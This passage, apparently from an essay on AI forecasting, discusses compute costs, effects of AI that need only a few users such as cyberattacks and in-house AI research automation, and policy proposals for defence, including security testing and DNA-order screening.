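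Customers might not get all of the savings. Todd noted this spring that an H100, which could run ten GPT-5-level workers, rented for about $2 an hour, or 20 cents per worker, while a typical American white-collar worker earned about $50 an hour. If AI could replace that worker, employers would bid up the price of chips. AGI could then be cheap to run in principle but too expensive for most uses until factories made more chips.

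### Effects that need only a few users

Some of AI's largest effects don't depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The House committees, for example, cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

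| Effect | Who has to use the AI | What could still delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | One company | Chips for experiments |
| A cyberattack | One attacker | The target's defences |
| A biological attack | A small group | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| A mathematical proof | One research team | Very little |
| A new medicine | One laboratory to find it, then many doctors | Clinical trials and approval |
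| Higher productivity across the economy | Most employers | Reorganisation, running costs and regulation |
| Mass unemployment | Most employers | The same delays, plus demand for new kinds of work |

The first row matters most for AGI forecasts. Even if "AI as Normal Technology" is right that the economy will take decades to change, an AI company could still automate its own research in 2027, because it needs no outside customers to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the lab. That is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment would come suddenly, but it does little to rule out harm from a small group with a dangerous model.

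Defence often needs more users than attack does. A few companies with a powerful model can find thousands of software flaws, as Project Glasswing's members did, but every hospital and power company that runs the software then has to install the fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for more of this work, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.
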